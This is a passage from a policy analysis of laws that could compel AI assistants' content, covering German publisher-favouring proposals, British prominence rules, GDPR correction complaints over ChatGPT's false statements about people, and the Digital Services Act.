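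Some proposals go well beyond a ban on discrimination. Oster and Busch would make AI search services cite and link their sources and make especially trustworthy publishers easy to find. Recommendations published by die medienanstalten (2026), the media authorities' joint organisation, suggest making intermediaries show minority and opposing opinions and favour public broadcasters and other quality journalism. Officials would have to decide which opinions and publishers qualify, as the FCC had to decide what counted as balance under the fairness doctrine.

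In 2020 Germany's federal health ministry and Google agreed that searches for certain illnesses would show a prominent box of text from the ministry's website. NetDoktor, a private health site, sued, and in 2021 a Munich court provisionally stopped the arrangement as a breach of competition law. Google had agreed to the box voluntarily, but the case suggests that publishers that lose readers, as well as developers, might resist a law like the example statute.

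### Prominence in Britain

Britain openly favours particular broadcasters. Its law has long required television guides to list the main BBC channels and other public service channels prominently, and the Media Act 2024 provides for similar treatment of apps such as BBC iPlayer on smart televisions. In July 2025 the media regulator, Ofcom, called for public broadcasters' programmes to be easy to find on YouTube too.

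The act's rules on radio are the closest it comes to covering AI. Voice assistants that the government designates must play a licensed British station when a user asks for it. This is the simplest kind of carriage, because the user names the station and the assistant adds nothing to the programme. The rule does not affect how a chatbot answers questions about the news.

In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI summaries, according to Library Learning Space (2026). This may help a large newspaper negotiate payment, but it gives publishers no right to be included, so it does nothing for a small newspaper that Google's summaries already leave out.

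### Correcting false statements about people

European data protection law is the most likely source of an order to change an AI assistant's answers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected. Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* describes an early complaint to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, presumably Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb.

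In March 2025, noyb filed a more serious complaint with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third, and had included true details about his life. The complaint asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and retrain the model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

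The complaint passed to Ireland's regulator, which had still not decided it about 20 months after noyb filed it. The law is also unsettled on whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A murder accusation with a real name and home town seems clearly to appear factual.

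Compelling corrections is fairly safe because they concern facts about one person, which officials can usually check without taking a political side. The duty is also narrow. A patient could use the GDPR to correct a false statement about their own illness, but not to make an assistant describe the research on that illness correctly.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers more subjects but is less prescriptive. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT would face additional obligations under the act. The act requires the largest services to assess and reduce risks to things such as elections and freedom of expression, without specifying what they must say. A developer that wants to please the regulator may still change its answers.

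### Comparing the designs

| Duty | Who picks the content | Is a viewpoint prescribed? | Can courts review it? | May the company add its own view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI rules | Officials define the risks and companies write the test questions | In effect, yes | Courts can't strike down the rules as unconstitutional | Only within official limits |
| European right of reply | The person criticised | No | Yes | Usually |
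| German discrimination ban | The company, by its own criteria | No | Yes | Yes |
| British prominence rules | Parliament and regulators pick the broadcasters | No | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR correction | The person affected, if the facts support them | No | Yes | Yes, without repeating the error |

China is the best evidence for the fear that compulsion produces propaganda, but it differs from the European countries on every point compared, so its experience can't show which safeguard matters most. It does show that a duty to answer can be worse than a duty to stay silent if officials also limit what the answer may contain, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

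Independent courts appear to matter a great deal. Russia was still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights when its courts began penalising Google, and Google could argue its case before them, but they sided with the state. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Google's favour about four years later. Russia had left the convention system by then, so the ruling gave Google little practical help.

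It is much less clear whether letting a company add its own view helps. European newspapers have printed replies without losing their editorial character, but nobody has measured what users believe after an assistant gives them a required text and then disagrees with it.

The hopes for content duties in Europe are also largely untested for AI. If the German states adopt a duty to favour trustworthy publishers, researchers could record which sources assistants link to, and how assistants describe the governing parties, before and after the duty takes effect.
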